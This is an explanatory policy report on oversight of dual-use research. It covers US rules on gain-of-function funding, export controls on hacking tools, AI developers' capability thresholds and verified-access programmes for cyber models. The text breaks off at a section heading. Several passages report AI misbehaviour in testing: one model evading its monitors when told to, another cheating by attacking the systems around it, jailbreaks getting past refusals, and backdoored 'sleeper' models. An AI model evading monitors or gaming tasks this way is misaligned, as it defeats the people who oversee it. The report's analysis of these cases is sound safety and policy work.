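Another footnote places the creation of mirror organisms under the first outcome. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life mostly uses one form of each, such as the left-handed amino acids that make up almost all of those in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

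The prohibition on mirror-organism research is the easiest part of the ban to defend. Nobody is known to have made such an organism, so the prohibition interrupts little existing work, and a mistake could threaten plants and animals as well as people. Scientists still disagree about whether to ban the research at this stage, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Science*. It adds that no government had formally outlawed such work.

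### One proposal from application to award

Suppose a university virologist wants to learn which changes in a bat coronavirus would weaken the protection an existing vaccine gives, and plans to apply to NIH for a grant.

Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project fits either definition and confirm the answer in a written statement called an attestation. Because the experiments might make a vaccine less effective, the virologist attests that the project could be potential DGOF research.

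The university's institutional review entity then helps the virologist prepare a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The entity has at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents, who would be among the first people at risk from an accident. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

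NIH checks the attestation and decides whether it might fund the project. If so, the virologist and the university's reviewers write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Waiting until then saves effort on applications that would have failed anyway.

NIH sends both documents to the independent third-party review body, a single group that serves all federal funding agencies. Its members should include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields. Intelligence and defence agencies may contribute information. The body should finish its review within 90 calendar days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent work on a declared emergency or national security. It then makes a recommendation to NIH, which takes the final decision.

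After the award, the university's reviewers check at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the risk increases, the work must stop while the university and NIH decide whether to change the plan. If the experiments might have become DGOF research, the virologist must stop at once and notify NIH within 24 hours.

A researcher who attests that a project raises no concern avoids most of these steps. Agency staff can still challenge the answer, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Reaching that limit might be difficult. If agencies passed on 10,000 negative attestations in a year, the body would have to audit 2,500 of them, or about 48 a week, on top of its main work. At an audit rate of 2%, a false attestation would have a 98% chance of not being selected.

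### Penalties and limits

Heavy penalties partly make up for the low chance of an audit. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Officials may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. Grant agreements must also state, in language taken from the False Claims Act, that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay. That law lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone knowingly obtains money with a false statement.

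The five-year penalty can also apply to someone who fails to recognise and report DGOF research that arose unexpectedly. Losing five years of funding may end a young scientist's career. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to watch their results closely, but also a reason to avoid any project whose results might surprise them.

The policy treats computational research much more leniently. Federal agencies may still fund purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a White House group will monitor research that combines biology with AI rather than prohibit it.

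This exemption protects a lot of harmless modelling, and a file can't infect anyone. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument that dangerous results can't be recalled, because a published design could spread much faster than a virus sample. Some developers have instead restricted who can use their biological AI models.

Private research is the largest gap. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for DGOF research funded by others and report it every year, but the government only "strongly" encourages the university to prevent such work. Scientists at the University of Alberta in Canada rebuilt horsepox virus from synthetic DNA with money from an American drug company, Tonix. Many scientists think the virus is extinct in nature, so the project would probably have matched the seventh outcome. The US funding ban still would not have stopped it.

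Officials acknowledge that covering all such research in the United States would require legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The bill too is concerned with federal funding, but a later president would at least find it harder to abolish a board set up by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists other options for Congress, including limiting which laboratories may do the work and supporting safer ways to study how viruses evolve.

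The rules for research abroad are stricter in that agencies may not fund any life sciences research, however harmless, in a country of concern or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. Elsewhere abroad, an agency must check that the laboratory's oversight meets US standards if the research could pose a threat.

### Biology's version of the pairing rule

The risk mitigation plan pairs threats with controls inside a single project. The policy names several types of safeguard, and the coronavirus team might use them like this:

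| Risk | Safeguard in the plan |
|---|---|
| The team creates a live virus that can evade the vaccine | Test the changes on particles that carry the virus's surface protein but can't multiply |
| Someone steals samples | Restrict access to the laboratory and its freezers |
| Someone copies the results from a computer | Encrypt the files and keep them off the main network |
| A partner company passes the method on | Set conditions on transfers of technology and intellectual property |
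| The published paper reveals the important mutations | Tell the journal about the concern before submitting |

The first safeguard is the most important because it changes the experiment itself. It removes the danger that a worker will catch an enhanced virus, but not the information hazard, since a list of mutations that weaken a vaccine is useful to an attacker no matter how the team found it. The last safeguard, telling a journal, is much weaker because it only starts a discussion, and the editor may publish everything.

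Every row has a safeguard, but the policy sets no maximum for the residual risk, so the reviewers decide how much is acceptable. The annual check helps because a plan that looked adequate on paper may fail in practice, for example if nobody locks the freezer.

When no control exists, the plan is stricter than the pairing rule in computer security. A software researcher with no fix for a flaw can wait and publish later, but NIH can't fund the coronavirus team's project at all unless the team finds a change that keeps the work out of the DGOF category. This holds even if the lab is secure and its staff are well trained.

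Virologists deciding whether to apply need to know if they can do potential DGOF research under such a plan, but the policy is unclear. According to one sentence, the plan is not for allowing "the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research", yet elsewhere the policy lets agencies fund potential DGOF research under such a plan. Officials may mean that researchers must redesign a project until it belongs to neither category, or the sentence may be badly drafted.

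### What has taken effect

The funding ban exists, but much of the system around it depends on guidance and committees that agencies had to create. Counting from 20 July, the policy sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Establish the independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Send guidance to research institutions and draw up the list of entities of concern |
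| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Finish each agency's own guidance, change grant terms, and have universities set up their review entities |

The two deadlines for guidance explain some confusion about when the policy starts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date, which fits the 120-day deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also used 120 days. But the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance suited to their own missions. Neither deadline automatically ends the 2025 suspension. The paused projects must wait until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists.

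NIH's undated page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still describes the suspended projects as paused until NIH sets its own requirements. NIH issued guidance on 13 November, but it concerned the purchase of synthetic DNA, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes.

NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules, which date from the 1970s and cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The draft concerns laboratory safety, while the July policy determines which experiments the government will fund. A university may soon have to apply both to the same project.

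### Supporters and critics

HHS welcomed the policy as a replacement for "weak oversight". It argued that officials should judge research by its possible consequences instead of checking a short list of pathogens, and pointed out that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests could continue under safeguards. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has defended the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. In his statement on the policy, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories.

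The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the banned categories. It said in a statement that shutting down such research would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious diseases. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in facilities and training to make the work safe. That investment would reduce accidents, but it wouldn't stop others from misusing a published method.

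In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. Supporters can answer that under the older policies, the agencies that wanted to fund the research also reviewed it, whereas the new body serves all the agencies and must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest. Its independence is less certain, since the funding agencies establish it and some of its members will be officials.

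Even people who favour tighter rules have doubts about the wording. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying it could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought officials intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

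The policy's wording gives Lipsitch good reason for concern. The U.S. Government promises a single, clear standard in its summary, yet the policy sets no thresholds for its most important words, such as "substantial", "significant" and "non-trivial". A cautious university could treat most work on pathogens as potential DGOF research, while a permissive one could use the footnote on medical benefits to excuse nearly anything. Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is harder to establish. But whatever officials intended, the policy could discourage harmless research, because a university risks its funding if it reports too little and loses only time if it reports too much.

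Detailed guidance with worked examples could solve much of this problem. It could state, for instance, that adding a common resistance gene to a laboratory strain doesn't require review. Publishing the reasons for past decisions would also help researchers predict future ones. The independent body must report its recommendations every year, though it may leave out information that could compromise security.

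### Review by journals

Journals can still catch a problem that funders missed, and they see privately funded work. In 2003, editors of leading journals issued a joint statement on publication and security, and many editors have since accepted that they may refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit. The July policy encourages journals to go further but doesn't require it. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review. Editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review.

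One journal decision closely followed the logic of withholding dangerous details until a defence exists. In 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They thought no available antitoxin would work against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their findings without the genetic sequence, so that doctors learned of the threat but others couldn't easily copy the toxin. Tests later showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence has since become public.

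That arrangement worked partly because the missing information was compact and the authors agreed to withhold it. Withholding part of the bird flu papers was harder, since other scientists needed the methods to check the results. A journal's refusal may also achieve little if the authors can publish elsewhere. *Science* and *Nature Communications* reportedly turned down the horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in 2018, after its committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

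Journal review is a useful second check but a poor substitute for review before the research begins. It comes too late to prevent an accident during the experiment, and if one journal refuses a paper, the authors may be able to publish it in a less cautious outlet.

### WHO's framework and national laws

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in September 2022, is voluntary guidance for governments, funders, universities, publishers and individual researchers. It brings together laboratory safety, protection against theft and the oversight of dual-use research. It offers principles, checklists and tools that each country can adapt, and the tools range from laws to training and codes of conduct. It has no equivalent of the US list of outcomes that governments should refuse to fund.

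This flexibility suits an organisation whose members range from countries with dozens of high-security laboratories to those with none. A small country can start by finding out which of its laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and add a review committee later. The framework also covers private research and work by amateurs, which a funding ban largely misses. Its weakness is that a government can endorse the principles and change nothing, whereas under the US policy, which covers fewer projects, a laboratory can lose its funding.

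A national law can apply widely and carry penalties. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires most laboratories that work with disease-causing microbes to have a licence, whoever funds the research. Applicants who plan to do research must also explain how they will manage the risks, including dual-use risks, and serious violations of the Act are crimes.

A licence to run a laboratory doesn't guarantee that anyone will evaluate a particular experiment. The horsepox team, working in Canada, approached the authorities before starting. According to a WHO committee that discussed the project in 2016, the researchers thought officials might not have fully appreciated the significance of ordering the virus's DNA from a commercial supplier.

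## The case for limiting who can use a capability

Prior review judges a project once, before it begins. It doesn't suit an AI model that searches code for flaws, because the model may receive millions of requests, and many of the dangerous ones look like ordinary security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix them before releasing a product, or from a thief who has copied the code from somebody else's server.

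A developer that treats all users the same cannot help programmers without also helping thieves. Supporters of verified access want the developer to check who is asking and why, and to open the most dangerous capabilities only to people who pass.

### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments tried to limit access to hacking tools before AI companies tried similar limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which 42 countries, including the United States and most of the EU, license exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

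The members defined intrusion software as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, and that takes or changes data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, so people who unknowingly carried an infected laptop across a border didn't break the rules. Exporters needed a licence for the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the "technology" (know-how) to develop it.

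Security researchers protested that the export rule covered their daily work. A researcher who explained to a foreign software maker how an attack got past its software's defences might be exporting controlled technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and went back to renegotiate. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

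In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or to respond to a cyber incident from their export controls. The exemption depends on the recipient and the purpose. A researcher can send an explanation of an attack to the people responsible for fixing the flaw, but may need a licence to sell the same explanation to a spyware company. The US rules, in force since March 2022, similarly allow most exports of these tools without a licence, but not if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use them to break into systems without permission.

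The precedent shows that a rule can distinguish between users of the same information, but that officials may draft it badly the first time. How well such a rule works also depends on the licensing authority. Italy, for example, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and did not withdraw it until 2016.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide which models need such limits. A developer describes a dangerous ability and states which safeguards it will add if a model acquires it. This lets developers match controls to threats that may not exist yet.

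Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For models above this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers that check requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model's weights. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

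OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a High model. It also requires them while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company never plans to release it, because someone could steal the model or it could do damage during testing.

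The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. It then draws up a response plan and, before release, reviews a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

| Developer | Threshold | Main consequence |
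|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, protected weights |
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | A reviewed safety argument before release |

Companies can rewrite these policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That worry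 is reasonable, but outsiders can no longer treat the strictest safeguards in Anthropic's table as a promise.

### From threat to safeguard: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

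OpenAI considered two threats. Attackers might use the model to break into well-defended systems, or the model might attack such systems without anyone asking it to. A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

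Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one case used two previously unknown flaws. Under expert supervision, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

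These results are strong evidence about browsers and operating systems. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether the results met it, and chose the more cautious rating.

To provide the required safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, made the model more cautious with accounts judged risky, and reserved advanced cybersecurity work for approved users. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

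A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and the other layers may stop one that gets past the model. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also watches for suspicious patterns across a risky user's conversations instead of judging each request separately.

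OpenAI tested for the second threat by giving the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The company also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out on 3 September, reports that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

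OpenAI released a restricted version of GPT-6 Astra to the public. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes a version that reviews code and patches flaws but will not write even a demonstration attack. A small group of testers received the full cybersecurity capabilities first.

### How OpenAI checks its users

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added tiers that let users do more if they went through more checks, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

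OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the tiers with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When an ordinary user asked for a demonstration attack, GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the attack and a dummy server to test it on, but still declined to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, built a tool for attacking live websites and tried it on a local test system.

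In August, OpenAI offered two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters around the general model. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each combination of model and tier completed advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack or getting past a login.

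| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for requests like these, because the model refuses them even with the filters off. Blue is useful for everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software, but OpenAI's most important decision is whom to admit to Red.

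Applicants to either tier must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and formally state that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents a thief from getting in with a stolen password alone.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more would join, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose partners largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100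 million people.

At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, which was a problem because a bank might find a flaw in software that thousands of other companies also used. In May Anthropic changed the rule, letting outsiders get some of the model's benefit without access to it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners could now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, provided they followed the usual responsible disclosure norms.

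Anthropic also runs a programme to which anyone with a paid account can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
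| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team access must provide evidence of real security work. A small testing firm, for example, can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference with the sensitive parts removed. The firm must also confirm that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

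Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, so a firm needs separate approval to test its customers' systems.

In its October 2024 safeguard plans, Anthropic called this kind of vetting a "compensating control". What the company knows about the user makes up for the relaxed filter.

### Fable and Mythos

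Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its strongest models in two versions. Claude Fable is available to the public, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted for vetted organisations. The current releases are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Most users lose little by having the restricted version. VKTR reported that when Fable and Mythos launched with version 5, sensitive requests to Fable, the restricted version, went to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. But some users need the blocked answers more than others, and a filter that affects one session in twenty on average could still stop most of a security researcher's work.

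Access can also depend on nationality. On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on the company's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, but said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

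Later that month the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Nationality was a poor guide to risk here, since restricting access by it shut out foreign defenders and Anthropic's own employees but would have let in an American criminal. The Wassenaar members had dealt with that problem in 2017 by making the exemption depend on what the recipient would do with the information.

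### Restricted biology models

Biologists are used to checks on who can work with dangerous materials. In the United States, a scientist must pass an FBI security assessment before working with anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus. AI developers now apply the idea to models. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind as models that companies have restricted because of dual-use risks.

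Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. When it first planned this kind of access in June, it intended to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. This follows the logic of verified access, because a vaccine researcher's work doesn't require breaking into computers.

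Checks on users should arguably be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity, because a vaccine usually takes much longer to make than a software patch. Biology also has better records to check against, since a researcher who works with dangerous pathogens usually belongs to an institution with a safety committee. The committee can confirm that a project exists, but it can't confirm what the researcher will ask the model outside work.

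### Should companies choose the defenders?

Under these programmes, private companies decide who gets the best tools for self-defence. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers of Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations. A hospital outside the group can't find out why another hospital is in it. *Policy Pulse* objects that companies are allocating these capabilities by private vetting instead of by licence or law. Google also allocates access this way through its Fairwind Program, which gives a cybersecurity version of Gemini only to "trusted defenders".

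OpenAI made a version of this objection in April, when only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview by Axios' count. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by letting far more people apply. But any developer that turns down some applicants is still choosing who gets access. By September, OpenAI was also starting with a small group.

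The companies can reply that somebody has to choose who gets access, because the alternatives are to release the capability to everyone or to no one. Published criteria make the choice fairer. OpenAI and Google hadn't published theirs by early September, according to *Policy Pulse*, whereas Anthropic's October page lists the documents applicants should prepare for each tier. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

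A government could decide who gets access instead, and would be more accountable to voters. But the June directive is an example of how that might go wrong, since by Anthropic's account it arrived late one afternoon without details of the danger. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules. A similar law for access could let companies run the checks while an outside body heard appeals. This would give defenders some protection against arbitrary decisions by companies or officials.

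### Independent researchers and small projects

Vetting favours organisations with compliance departments over independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, whom *Policy Pulse* said such programmes shut out. The early members listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are mostly banks, technology firms and security companies, which supports this point.

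Developers have since widened access to include individuals. Anthropic names open-source maintainers among the people who can apply for Defense Access, and aims to answer within two days. OpenAI has committed $10 million in model credits to teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. It also lets approved companies build its cyber models into products and services for their own customers, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A small clinic could then benefit from a model through its security supplier without passing the checks itself.

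These replies answer the objection for most defensive work, but not all of it. Independent researchers often have to write a working attack, because software makers tend to dismiss reported flaws that come without proof. Anthropic lets users develop attack code only from the Red Team tier, which individuals can't join. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, so verified access doesn't have to exclude them. Another obstacle is that maintainers who work under a pseudonym would have to show a company their passport to get help with their own code.

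Restrictions also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders have met high refusal rates on all the leading models. Verified access can reduce this problem only if applying is easier than switching to an unrestricted model.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

An attacker who can't pass the checks may steal the account of someone who has, and this risk grows with the number of people approved. If a developer approves 10,000 people and attackers take over one account in a thousand each year, they gain ten accounts a year. With 200 approved people, they would gain one every five years on average. Widening access to help small defenders therefore makes it more likely that attackers get the capability too.

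Restricted access has already failed at least once. Qiaeru reports that a group of outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted model during the first months of Glasswing.

Developers have responded mainly by making accounts harder to steal and easier to monitor. Red Team members at Anthropic need phishing-resistant logins, and the cap of 75 users per organisation limits the number of valuable accounts. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require such logins and ban long-lived access keys, which a thief could use for months. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse.

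Access to a hosted model is easier to revoke than access to older hacking tools. When thieves published the NSA's EternalBlue, nobody could take it back. A company that hosts a model can close a stolen account within minutes of noticing the theft, leaving the thief with only the answers already received. The theft is harder to notice if the thief's requests look like a penetration tester's ordinary work.

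Dishonest members are a harder problem because identity is much easier to verify than purpose. A passport proves a name, and a certificate proves that someone has learned to break into computers, but neither shows what that person will do. Verification still helps by making misuse traceable, so a criminal who has given a developer a passport and a selfie takes a bigger risk than one with an anonymous account.

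### Open-weight models

The most serious objection is that restrictions on one company's model achieve little once anybody can download another that is nearly as good. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

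The institute used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as a Claude model from February and got as far in the 32-step attack as a Claude model from the previous November. CAISI, a US government centre, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

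Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, refused some tasks but complied after they repeated the request a few times. It was also cheaper, at about $1.19 for a long attempt on a simulated network, versus $85 for the comparable Claude models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer still. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks. Fable is the restricted version of Anthropic's model, so these scores don't show how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks while they tested the model. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed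 an open release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. After that, neither Z.ai nor anyone else could check who was using the model.

Supporters of verified access accept that the lead it gives defenders is temporary. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It wants defenders to find and fix as many flaws as they can before then. UK AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare, but cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

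How much the lead is worth depends on how fast people fix things. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws, maintainers can fix 50 a month, and an equally good open model appears after five months:

flaws left for attackers = 1,000 − 5 × 50 = 750

A lead of ten months would reduce the number to 500, and so would fixing 100 flaws a month with the original lead. Developers can't control when a competitor publishes its weights, but they can pay for more people to write and check patches. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

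The same reasoning suggests that developers should relax each restriction as open models gain the same capability. Once criminals can download a capability, withholding it from an independent researcher no longer protects anyone. Anthropic has moved in this direction by expanding access from about 50 chosen partners in April to a programme with open applications, while keeping the strictest checks for the most dangerous uses.

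A short lead helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because even seven months would usually be too short to develop a vaccine and distribute it widely. UK AISI measured the gap only in cybersecurity, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter.

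## The case for self-governance in AI safety research

Verified access limits what customers can do with a model, but it doesn't settle what the people who build and test models should do with their findings. Some of those findings could help an attacker, even though most of the people producing them are trying to make AI safer. Supporters of self-governance would leave decisions about what to do with findings to researchers, their laboratories and the conferences where they publish, because these groups know the field and can act faster than a regulator.

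### How safety research can do harm

Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon have to try hard to get that help from it, because they will underestimate the danger if they stop at the first refusal. If they succeed, they learn which approaches work and may end up with dangerous answers on file.

Anyone can copy a published attack. For example, the strings of text that Zou and colleagues released in 2023 gave everybody jailbreaks to try.

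Some researchers deliberately train a model, usually a small one, to misbehave so they can study the fault and test remedies. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers described models that behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared in their instructions. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Developers needed this warning, but saboteurs could also learn from it that a planted fault might survive, so it is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

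Many researchers consider dual-use research essential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Their priorities include uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. They also want researchers to retrain openly released models to be harmful, to see how dangerous they could become. A team that does this then has a harmful model, which it must guard or delete.

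### Why researchers might be the best judges

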